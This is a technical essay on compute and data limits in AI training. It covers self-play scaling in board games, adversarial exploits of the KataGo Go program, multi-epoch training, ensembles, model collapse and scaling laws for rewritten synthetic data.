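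The compute needed for perfect play grows about sevenfold each time the board gains one row and one column, so it grows more than 100,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones also fitted the formula to only the smallest boards and compared its predictions with results on larger boards. The errors started small and shrank exponentially as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. Performance changed smoothly with both compute and board size, without sudden jumps that might have indicated a key insight.

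These results are good evidence that smaller boards can predict performance on a 9×9 board, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for far larger boards. When Jones measured every agent against one top player instead of all the others, the slope rose from 510 to 600 points, and that fit implies that each larger board needs almost ten times as much compute, rather than seven. Extrapolated to a 19×19 board, the size used in Go, the main formula gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for perfect play and the alternative gives about 3 × 10²⁶.

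So Hex fits Schaul's claim well. With exact feedback and enough capacity, agents improved until there was nothing left to learn. But time and resources can severely limit improvement when a slightly larger problem takes seven times as much compute.

### Other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated this kind of experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row in which players also rotate parts of the board. They describe a player's strength as γ, where Elo = 400 log₁₀(γ), and found that strength is a power law in training compute:

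γ ∝ C^0.55

Connect Four and Pentago had the same exponent, although Connect Four offers at most seven choices per move and Pentago up to 288. The curve again stayed straight until the agents came close to perfect play, which Neumann and Gros measured using game solvers.

The exponent corresponds to 220 Elo points for ten times more compute, compared with about 500 in Hex. An agent with ten times its opponent's compute should therefore score 78 percent, and would need about 210 times its opponent's compute to score 95 percent. The slopes differ so much that one game's slope is a poor guide to another's, and Neumann and Gros don't know why. The cause could be the games or the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width, while Neumann and Gros varied only width.

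They also found that the best network size grows as roughly C^0.62, so with ten times as much compute, the best network is about four times larger. By this measure, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. That would help explain why both training curves have long, nearly flat tails, but it assumes that a law for small networks playing simple games also holds for much deeper networks playing Go and chess.

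More compute can make a self-play agent worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that agents playing checkers and Oware, an African board game, became stronger as their networks grew to a certain size, then weaker as the networks grew further. The Oware agents weren't close to perfect play, since others trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

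The explanation seems to be how often the agents see each position. In all the games, they learned common positions best. Connect Four and Pentago fill up an empty board, so the most common positions are openings. In checkers and Oware, captures gradually empty the board, and many games pass through the same few endings. These endings are easy to play with a little search, but the larger Oware networks became better at evaluating them and worse at evaluating openings, which matter more. During training, the largest network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them. Neumann and Gros haven't established the cause, and leaving out the late positions doesn't by itself solve the problem. Still, the agents stalled well below the ceiling even though feedback was exact and resources were growing.

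### Training compute and playing compute

A program can also play better by searching longer before each move. Jones varied how much trained agents searched on the 9×9 board and measured how much search they needed to reach a given rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, down to a minimum search of one position. So an agent that examines 150 positions per move should be about as strong as one that examines ten but was trained with ten times the compute.

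Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, since search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a program is trained once and searches at every move, so if it will play enough games, training it longer reduces the total compute.

Forty days of self-play transferred only part of the strength of AlphaGo Zero's search into its network. With search, at five seconds per move, the program had a rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion.

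When thinking time is limited, a larger network isn't always better, because each evaluation takes longer and the program can do fewer of them. Neumann and Gros found that in Connect Four, with compute per move fixed, playing strength at first rose with network size but then stopped following that trend.

### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

Self-play programs learn from the positions in their own games. AlphaGo Zero's designers therefore added some randomness to its training games, both in choosing early moves and in deciding which moves to search. This exposes the program to a wider range of positions, but not necessarily to every kind that an unusual opponent could create.

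Wang and colleagues looked for such positions in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by AlphaZero-style self-play and had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. They trained an adversary by a similar method, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's parameters.

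The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues fixed this fairly easily by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the outcome, and the program remained about as strong as before.

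They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72 percent. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

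The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, yet most amateurs can beat the adversary. An Elo curve from self-play can't reveal this kind of weakness, because it mostly compares a program with earlier versions of itself, which don't try the attack. The same strategy also beat other superhuman programs without further training of the adversary, and human experts learned to use it themselves.

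In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real programs have finite training and a limited network, and in KataGo's case neither copy had much incentive to build the ring-shaped groups that the adversary exploits. The weakness therefore looks like the failure of coverage that Schaul describes. Every game was scored correctly, but that couldn't teach KataGo to handle positions that rarely came up in self-play.

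Attempts to repair the weakness suggest that missing positions aren't the whole explanation. KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained adversary still won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added positions from newer attacks, but another ring-based adversary won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest that the extra training made the attack harder. But KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular examples and not the general principle, which human players find easy.

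The repairs so far have relied on external data, because people had to find each weakness and add the right positions to training. A closed system could instead use part of its compute to train adversaries against itself, since an adversary of this kind needs only the rules and a copy of the program it attacks. The KataGo results give little reason to think that a few rounds of this would be enough.

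## Training repeatedly on a fixed body of text

A Go program can generate new training data by playing more games, but a language model with a fixed corpus can't get new human text by using more compute. The simplest use for the extra compute is to train on the same text for more epochs, or full passes. Most early large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing data at all.

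### What another pass is worth

Later work on this question builds on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, for which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models on parts of a web corpus. The largest had about 9 billion parameters, and runs lasted up to 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, they trained two 8.7-billion-parameter models for 178 billion tokens each. One trained on new text throughout, while the other made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher.

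To generalise from such results, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that a model learns a fixed fraction δ of the information in a token each time it trains on it. Each repetition is then worth 1 − δ times as much as the one before. For U unique tokens, the total value is the series U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U and so on, which is approximately

D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

D' is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant equal to (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the fraction of value lost with each repetition. The fit gave R* ≈ 15.4, so each repetition is worth about 6 percent less than the last.

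| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes of fresh text | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| no limit | 16.4 | 0% |

However many passes a model makes, the text is never worth more than 16.4 times its size in new text. Putting this limit into the Chinchilla law lowers the loss floor for one trillion tokens from about 1.87 to 1.77, though this calculation combines constants from two separate fits. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of human text uses the same research to allow for repetition. In that estimate, Villalobos and colleagues took a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times from the research, but chose a value near the lower end because reaching the upper end would require an impractical number of passes.

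### When repetition does harm

In this formula, repeated text can stop helping a model but can never make it worse. In practice, too many passes cause overfitting, in which the model increasingly memorises details of its training text and its loss on unseen text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in their own experiments and left out the runs where they could identify it, because their formula could not represent it.

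Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count every repeated token as fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P · R · N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. It grows with each repetition, and grows faster for a large model on a small corpus. In their main experiments P was about 0.023. For a model with as many parameters as unique tokens, ten passes therefore add about 0.21 to the loss. This formula explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among their multi-epoch runs, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula.

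P depends on how developers train the model. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a pattern has to keep recurring in the text to have a lasting effect. Using ten times the usual weight decay reduced P by about 70 percent. R* also varies. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted it, they got 7.8 with ordinary weight decay, 14 with strong weight decay, and 24 on the 2023 team's own runs. These values would make a corpus worth at most about 9, 15 or 25 times its size.

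The two teams also disagreed about how to use extra compute. The 2023 paper recommended putting more of it into additional passes than into larger models. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to a Chinchilla formula whose constants came from another team's models, and found that refitting the formula reversed the recommendation. They then tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and the same compute. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes reached a loss of 2.88, while one with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, following the older law, reached 2.96.

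Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of each size on varying amounts of fresh text, then used the results to find how much fresh text would have matched each repeated run. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, it took about ten passes. The 2023 formula predicts about 25. Part of the difference may be because they trained without weight decay.

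Larger models overfit sooner on the same text. When trained on one billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, while one with 2 billion parameters did so after fewer than four. Training on each chunk of text many times in a row was far worse than repeatedly going through the whole corpus. Code also tolerated less repetition than prose.

For a corpus of 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters after 5.3 passes, which takes only about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. With this training method, and within the range of sizes they tested, any further compute makes the model worse, whether it is used for more parameters or more passes.

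### Comparing methods by their floors

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimated the lowest loss that different training methods could reach on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. For each method, they trained models of several sizes and fitted a curve to the losses. They then compared the losses that the curves approach as model size increases.

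The standard method has no such curve because it overfits. Even with the number of passes tuned for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay as well, and the largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. Doubling the model halves its distance from the floor of 3.43. In the Chinchilla law, halving the penalty for a finite model takes one nearly eight times as large. Very large models are therefore of little use here. According to the formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the floor.

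Training several models and combining them into an ensemble gave a lower floor. The members share a design and training text, but start from different random parameters and process the text in different orders. To predict a token, the ensemble averages the members' log-probabilities and rescales the result. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated floor for a single model of any size. One theory is that text contains many useful features, and a single model tends to learn some of them while separately trained models learn others. Consistent with this, large ensembles worked best when each member was somewhat overfitted, having trained for more passes with less weight decay.

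| Method | Lowest loss on 200 million tokens | Text the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 (measured) | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 2.29 times as much |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 (extrapolated) | not reported |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited-size models | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 5.17 times as much |

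The gains are only partly extrapolated. An ensemble of five trained models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation transfers much of the ensemble's ability to a single smaller model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of its size. Its loss was 3.36, below the estimated floor for single models trained only on the original text.

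Even a single teacher of the same size as the student produced a better student. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because everything the student learned still came from the original 200 million tokens. The first model hadn't extracted all the information in the corpus, and more computation recovered some of what it missed.

Kim and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each method, they fitted the best achievable loss to A/D^α + E, where D is now the number of unique tokens. The exponents were nearly identical, between 0.23 and 0.24, and the values of E were between 1.89 and 1.96. If the methods share an exponent and a value of E, using a better method is equivalent to multiplying a corpus of any size by a fixed factor, in this case about five. Each further improvement would still need the same proportional increase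 in text as before.

The estimates of E are much less certain than the measured gains. For the ensembles, each estimate comes from three successive stages of curve-fitting, first over the number of members, then over model size, then over corpus size. The last curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only four points, all with losses far above E. The similarity of the three exponents is weak evidence that the fivefold gain would continue at much larger sizes.

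The lower losses carried over to other tests. The best ensemble scored about 9 percent better than the best standard model on three sets of simple science and common-sense questions. Kim and colleagues also gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model further training on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on 73 billion. Some of that advantage came from better settings. Reducing the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment, raised a single model's score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent on the same 4 billion tokens.

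### Many models from each training run

Training every member of an ensemble from scratch repeats a lot of work. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) instead collects many models from each training run. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, starts high, falls almost to zero over two passes through the text, then jumps back up and falls again. *q0* saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. The high rate pushes the model away from its previous solution, and the low rate lets it settle into a new one, so the saved copies are all reasonably good but make different errors. Weight decay moves in the opposite direction to the learning rate.

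After the first few cycles, the model also learns to match the predictions of the previous copy, a step that Mandal and colleagues call chain distillation. The corpus shows only which token came next, while the previous copy gives a probability for every token, including plausible alternatives. Finally, they use a small set of text kept out of training to decide how much weight each copy gets. This text is additional data, though a closed system could set aside part of its own corpus instead.

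A model with 1.8 billion parameters was trained on 100 million tokens. The baseline was an ensemble of eight separately trained models, which made 256 passes over the data in total and reached a loss of 3.048. With the new method, a single training run matched that loss after about 56 passes, and two runs with 256 passes in total reached 3.003. Without chain distillation, the two runs reached 3.028.

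A larger version used almost four times as many passes, 960, and reached a loss of 2.987, which was only 0.016 lower. Mandal and colleagues didn't estimate a floor, but the curve had clearly flattened. They report that a reference model would need 12.9 times as much text to match the larger version. This figure isn't comparable with the factor of 5.17 above because the reference model is different. Their eight-model baseline already scored about 10 on the same scale. The best results also require running all the saved copies for every prediction. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the copies into one model but haven't tried it.

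### A law for unique and total examples

The Chinchilla law has one quantity for data, which combines the amount of text available with the amount of training. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate them. With U as the number of unique examples and D as the total, counting repeats, their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

The three terms of h measure the effects of too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. L₀ is the loss from guessing uniformly at random, which is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. When h is small, the law is much like Chinchilla's. As h grows, the loss approaches L₀ but can't exceed it. L is the lowest loss reached at any point in training, so the law applies when developers stop training before the model gets worse.

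With unlimited training on a fixed corpus, the middle term disappears. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives the best model size:

N* = (αa·U^δ / γc)^(1/(α+γ))

For a fixed body of text, loss is lowest at some model size N*. A smaller model can't represent enough of what the text contains, and a larger one overfits. More compute can't reduce the loss below its value at N*.

Bryant and Liu tested the law on nine sets of training runs in areas including language, image recognition and physics simulation. They fitted it to runs that used less compute and predicted the runs that used the most, then repeated the test by predicting the runs with the most unique data. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. On the 2023 team's highest-compute runs, its typical error was about 6 percent, compared with 8 percent for the effective-data formula.

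Bryant and Liu's best size, N*, is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that models kept improving as they grew. Kim and colleagues adjusted weight decay for every size, while Bryant and Liu fit each set of constants to a single training method, so N* is the size at which a particular method starts to fail. A developer who keeps adjusting the method can go past it, although the 3.43 floor suggests there isn't much to gain from size alone.

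### Filtering the corpus or keeping all of it

Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect, so a fixed collection includes text they haven't trained on. They can make many passes over the best text or fewer passes over all of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared these options on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Five filters kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave a lower loss than any of the filtered versions.

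Large models could apparently learn something from very poor text. Adding documents whose words were in random order hurt small models but eventually helped larger ones, perhaps because related words still appeared in the same document. These were extra documents, so the experiment doesn't show that scrambling existing text would help.

Other developers have had good results with the opposite approach. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 20 billion parameters, that made four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality text. The developers chose this over one pass through a larger, lower-quality corpus because of their earlier experiments. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models that trained repeatedly on a small, information-rich selection did better on benchmarks than models that kept training on new, randomly chosen text. The advantage lasted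 well beyond four passes.

These findings are compatible if the best choice depends on compute. Mohri and colleagues extended their comparison to samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to the full archive of 240 trillion. They predict that unfiltered text would start to outperform text selected by a standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, more than a million times the compute used to train Chinchilla, so filtering makes sense for now.

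### Diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A second pass over the same text therefore trains them on exactly the same prediction tasks as the first. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, using the text on both sides. A sentence of 20 tokens has about a million possible patterns of hidden and visible tokens, so the model rarely trains on the same pattern twice.

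*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) compared autoregressive and diffusion models with one billion parameters. Every model processed 96 billion tokens, but the amount of unique text ranged from 96 billion tokens down to 0.5 billion (192 passes). Autoregressive models did better when unique text was plentiful, and diffusion models when it was scarce. By the paper's estimate, diffusion models got more than three times as much value from the same text, and their results hardly declined even at 192 passes.

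A much smaller experiment found the same pattern. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each type on 50 million tokens of simple stories. The autoregressive model learned faster but began overfitting between its fourth and fifth passes. The diffusion model was still improving when training ended after about six and a half passes.

The advantage may come more from the varied exercises than from diffusion itself. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore studies which forms of this variation can reduce overfitting in autoregressive models. Chai and Xiong tested a simpler kind by splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. This slightly increased the loss at 4 passes or fewer but removed about three quarters of the rise in loss between 4 and 16 passes. It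 is unclear how much of diffusion's lead would remain against autoregressive models that also have carefully tuned weight decay.

### Larger corpora

Better training methods lower the loss that can be reached on a fixed corpus, but none has been shown to remove the limit. Whenever researchers have scaled an autoregressive method far enough, its loss has stopped falling or started to rise. The same may happen with diffusion models after more passes over the data.

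Nearly all this evidence comes from tiny corpora, and most of the models had 2 billion parameters or fewer. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, about 6,000 times as many as the largest corpus in Kim and colleagues' experiments and 100,000 times as many as the one used for *q0*.

Even if the fivefold gain held at that size, it would reduce loss much less. With 200 million tokens, it lowered loss from 3.75 to 3.17. With 10 trillion tokens, the original Chinchilla constants imply that it would lower the lowest achievable loss only from about 1.78 to 1.75. These methods may therefore matter most where text is scarce, such as in small languages and specialised fields.

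## Training on text the model wrote

A system with a fixed corpus and spare compute can also train on new text that its model writes. Performance declines if each model trains only on unfiltered text from the previous one. But if a model restates documents from the corpus, and the originals stay in the training set, the next model can outperform one trained on the originals alone.

### How rare facts disappear

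Researchers call the decline model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. At first a model loses the rare parts of the original data, and later its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original. Errors build up because each sample of text is finite, a network can't represent the data exactly, and training is imperfect. Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse.

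For example, suppose a corpus contains a million sentences, and 1,000 facts appear in one sentence each. A model learns every frequency exactly and writes a million new sentences. Each rare fact should appear once on average, but the chance that it never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. The next model trains only on the new sentences, so a missing fact is lost permanently. The table shows what happens over several rounds.

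| Rounds | Lost facts, if each began in one sentence | Lost facts, if each began in ten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

After ten rounds, about 160 of the 1,000 facts remain, but they have become more common, with an average of six sentences each. The text still has about as many sentences on obscure subjects, so a spot check could easily miss the loss. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

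Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage, the next model trained on those continuations, and so on. Later models had higher perplexity than the first, though still well below 115. When each round included a random 10 percent of the original data, performance declined only slightly. Some of the narrowing probably came from generating the text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones even when the model has learned them.

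### Missing rare events and the scaling law

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out how this loss changes a scaling law. In their simplest model, knowledge consists of separate items. The i-th most common item appears with a probability proportional to i^−β, and a learner knows an item once it has appeared in the training data. With T real examples, the error falls as T^−c, where c = 1 − 1/β. If the examples come from a generator that produces only the k most common items, the error becomes

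error ≈ T^−c + k^−(β−1)

More generated data reduces the first term but not the second. The cut-off at k can be deliberate, since developers often restrict a model to its more probable next tokens. It also arises by chance, because a generator trained on T₀ real examples has only encountered about T₀^(1/β) different items. In that case the second term equals T₀^−c, and after n rounds it is n times as large:

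error ≈ T^−c + n·T₀^−c

With β = 1.5, for example, c is 1/3. If the first generator learned from a million real examples, T₀^−c is 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, a million generated examples give an error of 0.02, and an unlimited number give 0.01. After five rounds, unlimited generated data gives an error of 0.05. Training on a billion real examples would give an error of 0.001.

Dohmatob and colleagues found the same flattening when they trained small networks to calculate the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Large divisors are rare in random pairs. A network trained on correct answers kept learning new divisors after one trained on another network's answers had stopped.

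They also proved that adding even a small share π of real data eventually gets the error falling again, roughly as (πT)^−c. Since πT is the number of real examples, the error keeps falling only if that number keeps growing, which limits how much this result helps a closed system.

### Keeping the original text

Most early experiments on model collapse threw away the old data in each round. In practice developers can keep it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two approaches in experiments with several kinds of model, then analysed linear regression, where the calculation is exact. If e₁ is the error of the first model, trained on real data, the error after n rounds is

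- n · e₁ if each round's data replaces the last
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · e₁ if the data accumulates.

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the original if each round's data replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if the data accumulates. Data from round i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated training set, so its noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

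Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Loss rose from round to round when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. When the researchers discarded the original stories but let the generated dataset grow at the same pace, the models still got worse, but more slowly. Image models degraded a little even when data accumulated, and their generated faces lost details such as glasses.

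Keeping the original data greatly limits the damage, but that doesn't mean generated data is useful. In the regression model, training on the accumulated data never beats the first fit, even though each round takes more compute than the last. The language models that improved had also trained for more steps, which may explain the improvement.

### Self-training with larger models

Some researchers reported that language models collapsed when trained on their own output, while others reported that they could improve. The studies reporting collapse mostly used small models and crude sampling, and those reporting improvement mostly used capable models with carefully designed prompts and filters. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) separated these factors by using crude sampling with capable models.

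The experiment used OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, because their developers had published the training text. In each of three rounds, a model generated one billion tokens and then continued training on them. It wrote each passage either without a prompt or from a prompt of 3 or 64 tokens from the original corpus.

| Model | Average score on six benchmarks: before → after three rounds | Perplexity on the original corpus: before → after three rounds |
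|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 59.9 → 58.4 to 59.0 | 11.04 → 11.84 to 12.01 |
| 13 billion parameters | 65.3 → 63.1 to 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.07 to 10.24 |

The average score was below its starting value after every round, whatever the prompt length. Perplexity also rose, except that for the larger model with no prompt it fell from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round before rising. That improvement is doubtful, because perplexity rose in a control experiment with the same setting.

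Filtering the generated text didn't help either. Nakamura and colleagues had the smaller model write three times as much text and kept the third that was most predictable to the model, least predictable or in between. None of these selections raised the average score or lowered perplexity. Training on a billion tokens from the developers' own corpora lowered perplexity in both models, so the training settings weren't the cause. As a judge, GPT-4o increasingly chose the original corpus over the generated text. When the smaller model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o chose the generated text in 11 percent of comparisons after one round and 1 percent after three.

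The declines are small, equivalent to a loss increase of 0.05 to 0.08, and three rounds are too few to show where the process would end. But the results do show that a capable model isn't enough to make naive self-training work. Nakamura and colleagues also suggest that reported self-improvement comes from pipelines in which human designers add outside intelligence. That is plausible, but they didn't test any such pipeline.

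### A scaling law for rewriting

Rewriting is a simple pipeline of this kind. A developer gives the model a document from the corpus and asks for another version, such as a list of frequently asked questions. This largely avoids the random loss of rare facts, because the original document stays in the training set and the model may copy a fact found only there each time it rewrites the document.

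Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied how much of a training set should consist of rewrites. They fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

N is the number of parameters, D the total number of training tokens, T the number of distinct natural tokens available, and R the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The first two terms come from the Chinchilla law. F is the penalty for repeating natural text, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues so that it shrinks as R grows.

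The main change is that the loss floor, E, now depends on R:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

This treats the test text as having a part of size λₙ that natural text covers better and a part of size λₛ that rewrites cover better. ρₙ measures how well rewrites cover the first part compared with natural text, and ρₛ measures how well natural text covers the second compared with rewrites. As R increases, the first logarithm raises the loss because there is less natural text, while the second lowers it because there are more rewrites. The first few rewrites help most, so the best share of rewrites is often between zero and one.

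The formula assumes that rewrites change the floor but not how quickly a model approaches it. This was roughly true in the experiments with plentiful natural text, where the gain from a given share of rewrites was almost the same across a 3,333-fold range of compute.

Generating text also takes compute. For a rewriter with N_r parameters, the total cost is

6ND + 4·N_r·R·D

A rewriter with N_r parameters uses about 2N_r operations for each token it reads and another 2N_r for each token it writes. If the original and rewritten texts are equally long and the rewriter has the same number of parameters, N, as the model in training, it takes 10N operations to generate a rewritten token and train on it, compared with 6N to train on a natural one. These figures leave out the operations used to train the rewriter.

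### Five billion tokens and a rewriter of the same size

Roberts and colleagues' main test with a limited corpus used five billion tokens of educational web pages. They kept only pages archived before 2023, to reduce the amount of text that language models had written. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they also trained an equally large rewriter on one pass through the same text. The rewriters turned documents into tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and lists of questions and answers.

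They measured compute in "epoch budgets", where a budget of 24 is enough for 24 passes over the natural text. At each budget from 3 to 24, they tried six proportions of rewritten text, for 192 training runs in all. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, averaged over 16 sources, including Wikipedia, social media and computer code.

The best share of rewrites in the training mixture rose with compute at every model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share was 0.13 at a budget of 3 and 0.71 at a budget of 24. At every size, the best mixture also reached a lower loss than any run on natural text alone.

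At a budget of 24, generating the rewrites uses about a third of the compute, so the model trains on fewer tokens than it would with natural text alone. With R = 0.71, the total is

D = 3 × 24 × 5 billion / (3 + 2 × 0.71) ≈ 81 billion tokens

The model trains once on each of about 58 billion rewritten tokens. It also trains on 23.6 billion natural tokens, which is 4.7 passes over the original text. The alternative is to train on 120 billion natural tokens, or 24 passes.

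The fitted constants for the 3-billion-parameter model show where the improvement comes from:

| Part of the loss, in bits per byte | 24 passes over natural text | Mixture with 71% rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for this model size and mixture | 1.078 | 1.127 |
| Too little training | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| Repetition | 0.400 | 0.005 |
| Predicted loss | 1.508 | 1.171 |
| Measured loss | 1.512 | about 1.165 |

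By this calculation, the rewrites are somewhat worse training material than fresh natural text, since they raise the floor by about 0.05. They help because they almost eliminate the penalty for repetition.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Stopping the natural-text run at its best point would have given a loss of 1.241, not 1.512. Roberts and colleagues also chose their training settings using a small model trained without repeated data. Much stronger weight decay, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, might have narrowed the gap further.

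The benefit also depended on the task. For the 3-billion-parameter model, mixtures did better than natural text alone on mathematics and code at every budget, but worse on general question answering up to a budget of 6.

By the end of the experiment, extra compute barely reduced the loss. The best mixture's loss fell from about 1.169 at a budget of 21 to 1.165 at 24, while the loss of the mixture with 47 percent rewrites rose slightly. According to the fitted formula, doubling the budget to 48 would leave the lowest possible loss at about 1.16. This is an extrapolation, and the formula's typical error is 0.015, but it suggests that rewriting lowers the minimum loss achievable with a fixed corpus and that further compute cannot push the loss below that minimum.

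### What came from outside the corpus

Besides the five billion tokens, Roberts and colleagues trained each rewriter on examples from GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, because a model that has only learned to predict web pages generally doesn't follow instructions. GLM-5.2 rewrote 1,000 documents in each of the four styles, which came to 7 million tokens, or about 0.14 percent of the size of the corpus. GLM-5.2 and another outside model also judged which version of each rewriter to use.

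Seven million tokens can't contain much factual knowledge, but a model can learn from them what a good tutorial or table looks like. Another experiment suggests that outside training material can have a larger effect than its size implies. Roberts and colleagues gave the one-billion-parameter rewriter the fuller instruction training developed for SmolLM2, a small open model. This lowered the loss in all 15 runs they compared, by an average of 0.046. About 80 percent of the reduction came from two of the 16 test sources, one of which was computer code. Since the original corpus contained little code, some of that gain may have come from new knowledge rather than better rewriting.

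Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, found pairs of similar documents in the corpus, such as a research paper and code that implements it. They trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other, then used it to write new companions for documents throughout the corpus. This method doesn't need example rewrites from a stronger model, and nobody has to provide a prompt or a sample answer.

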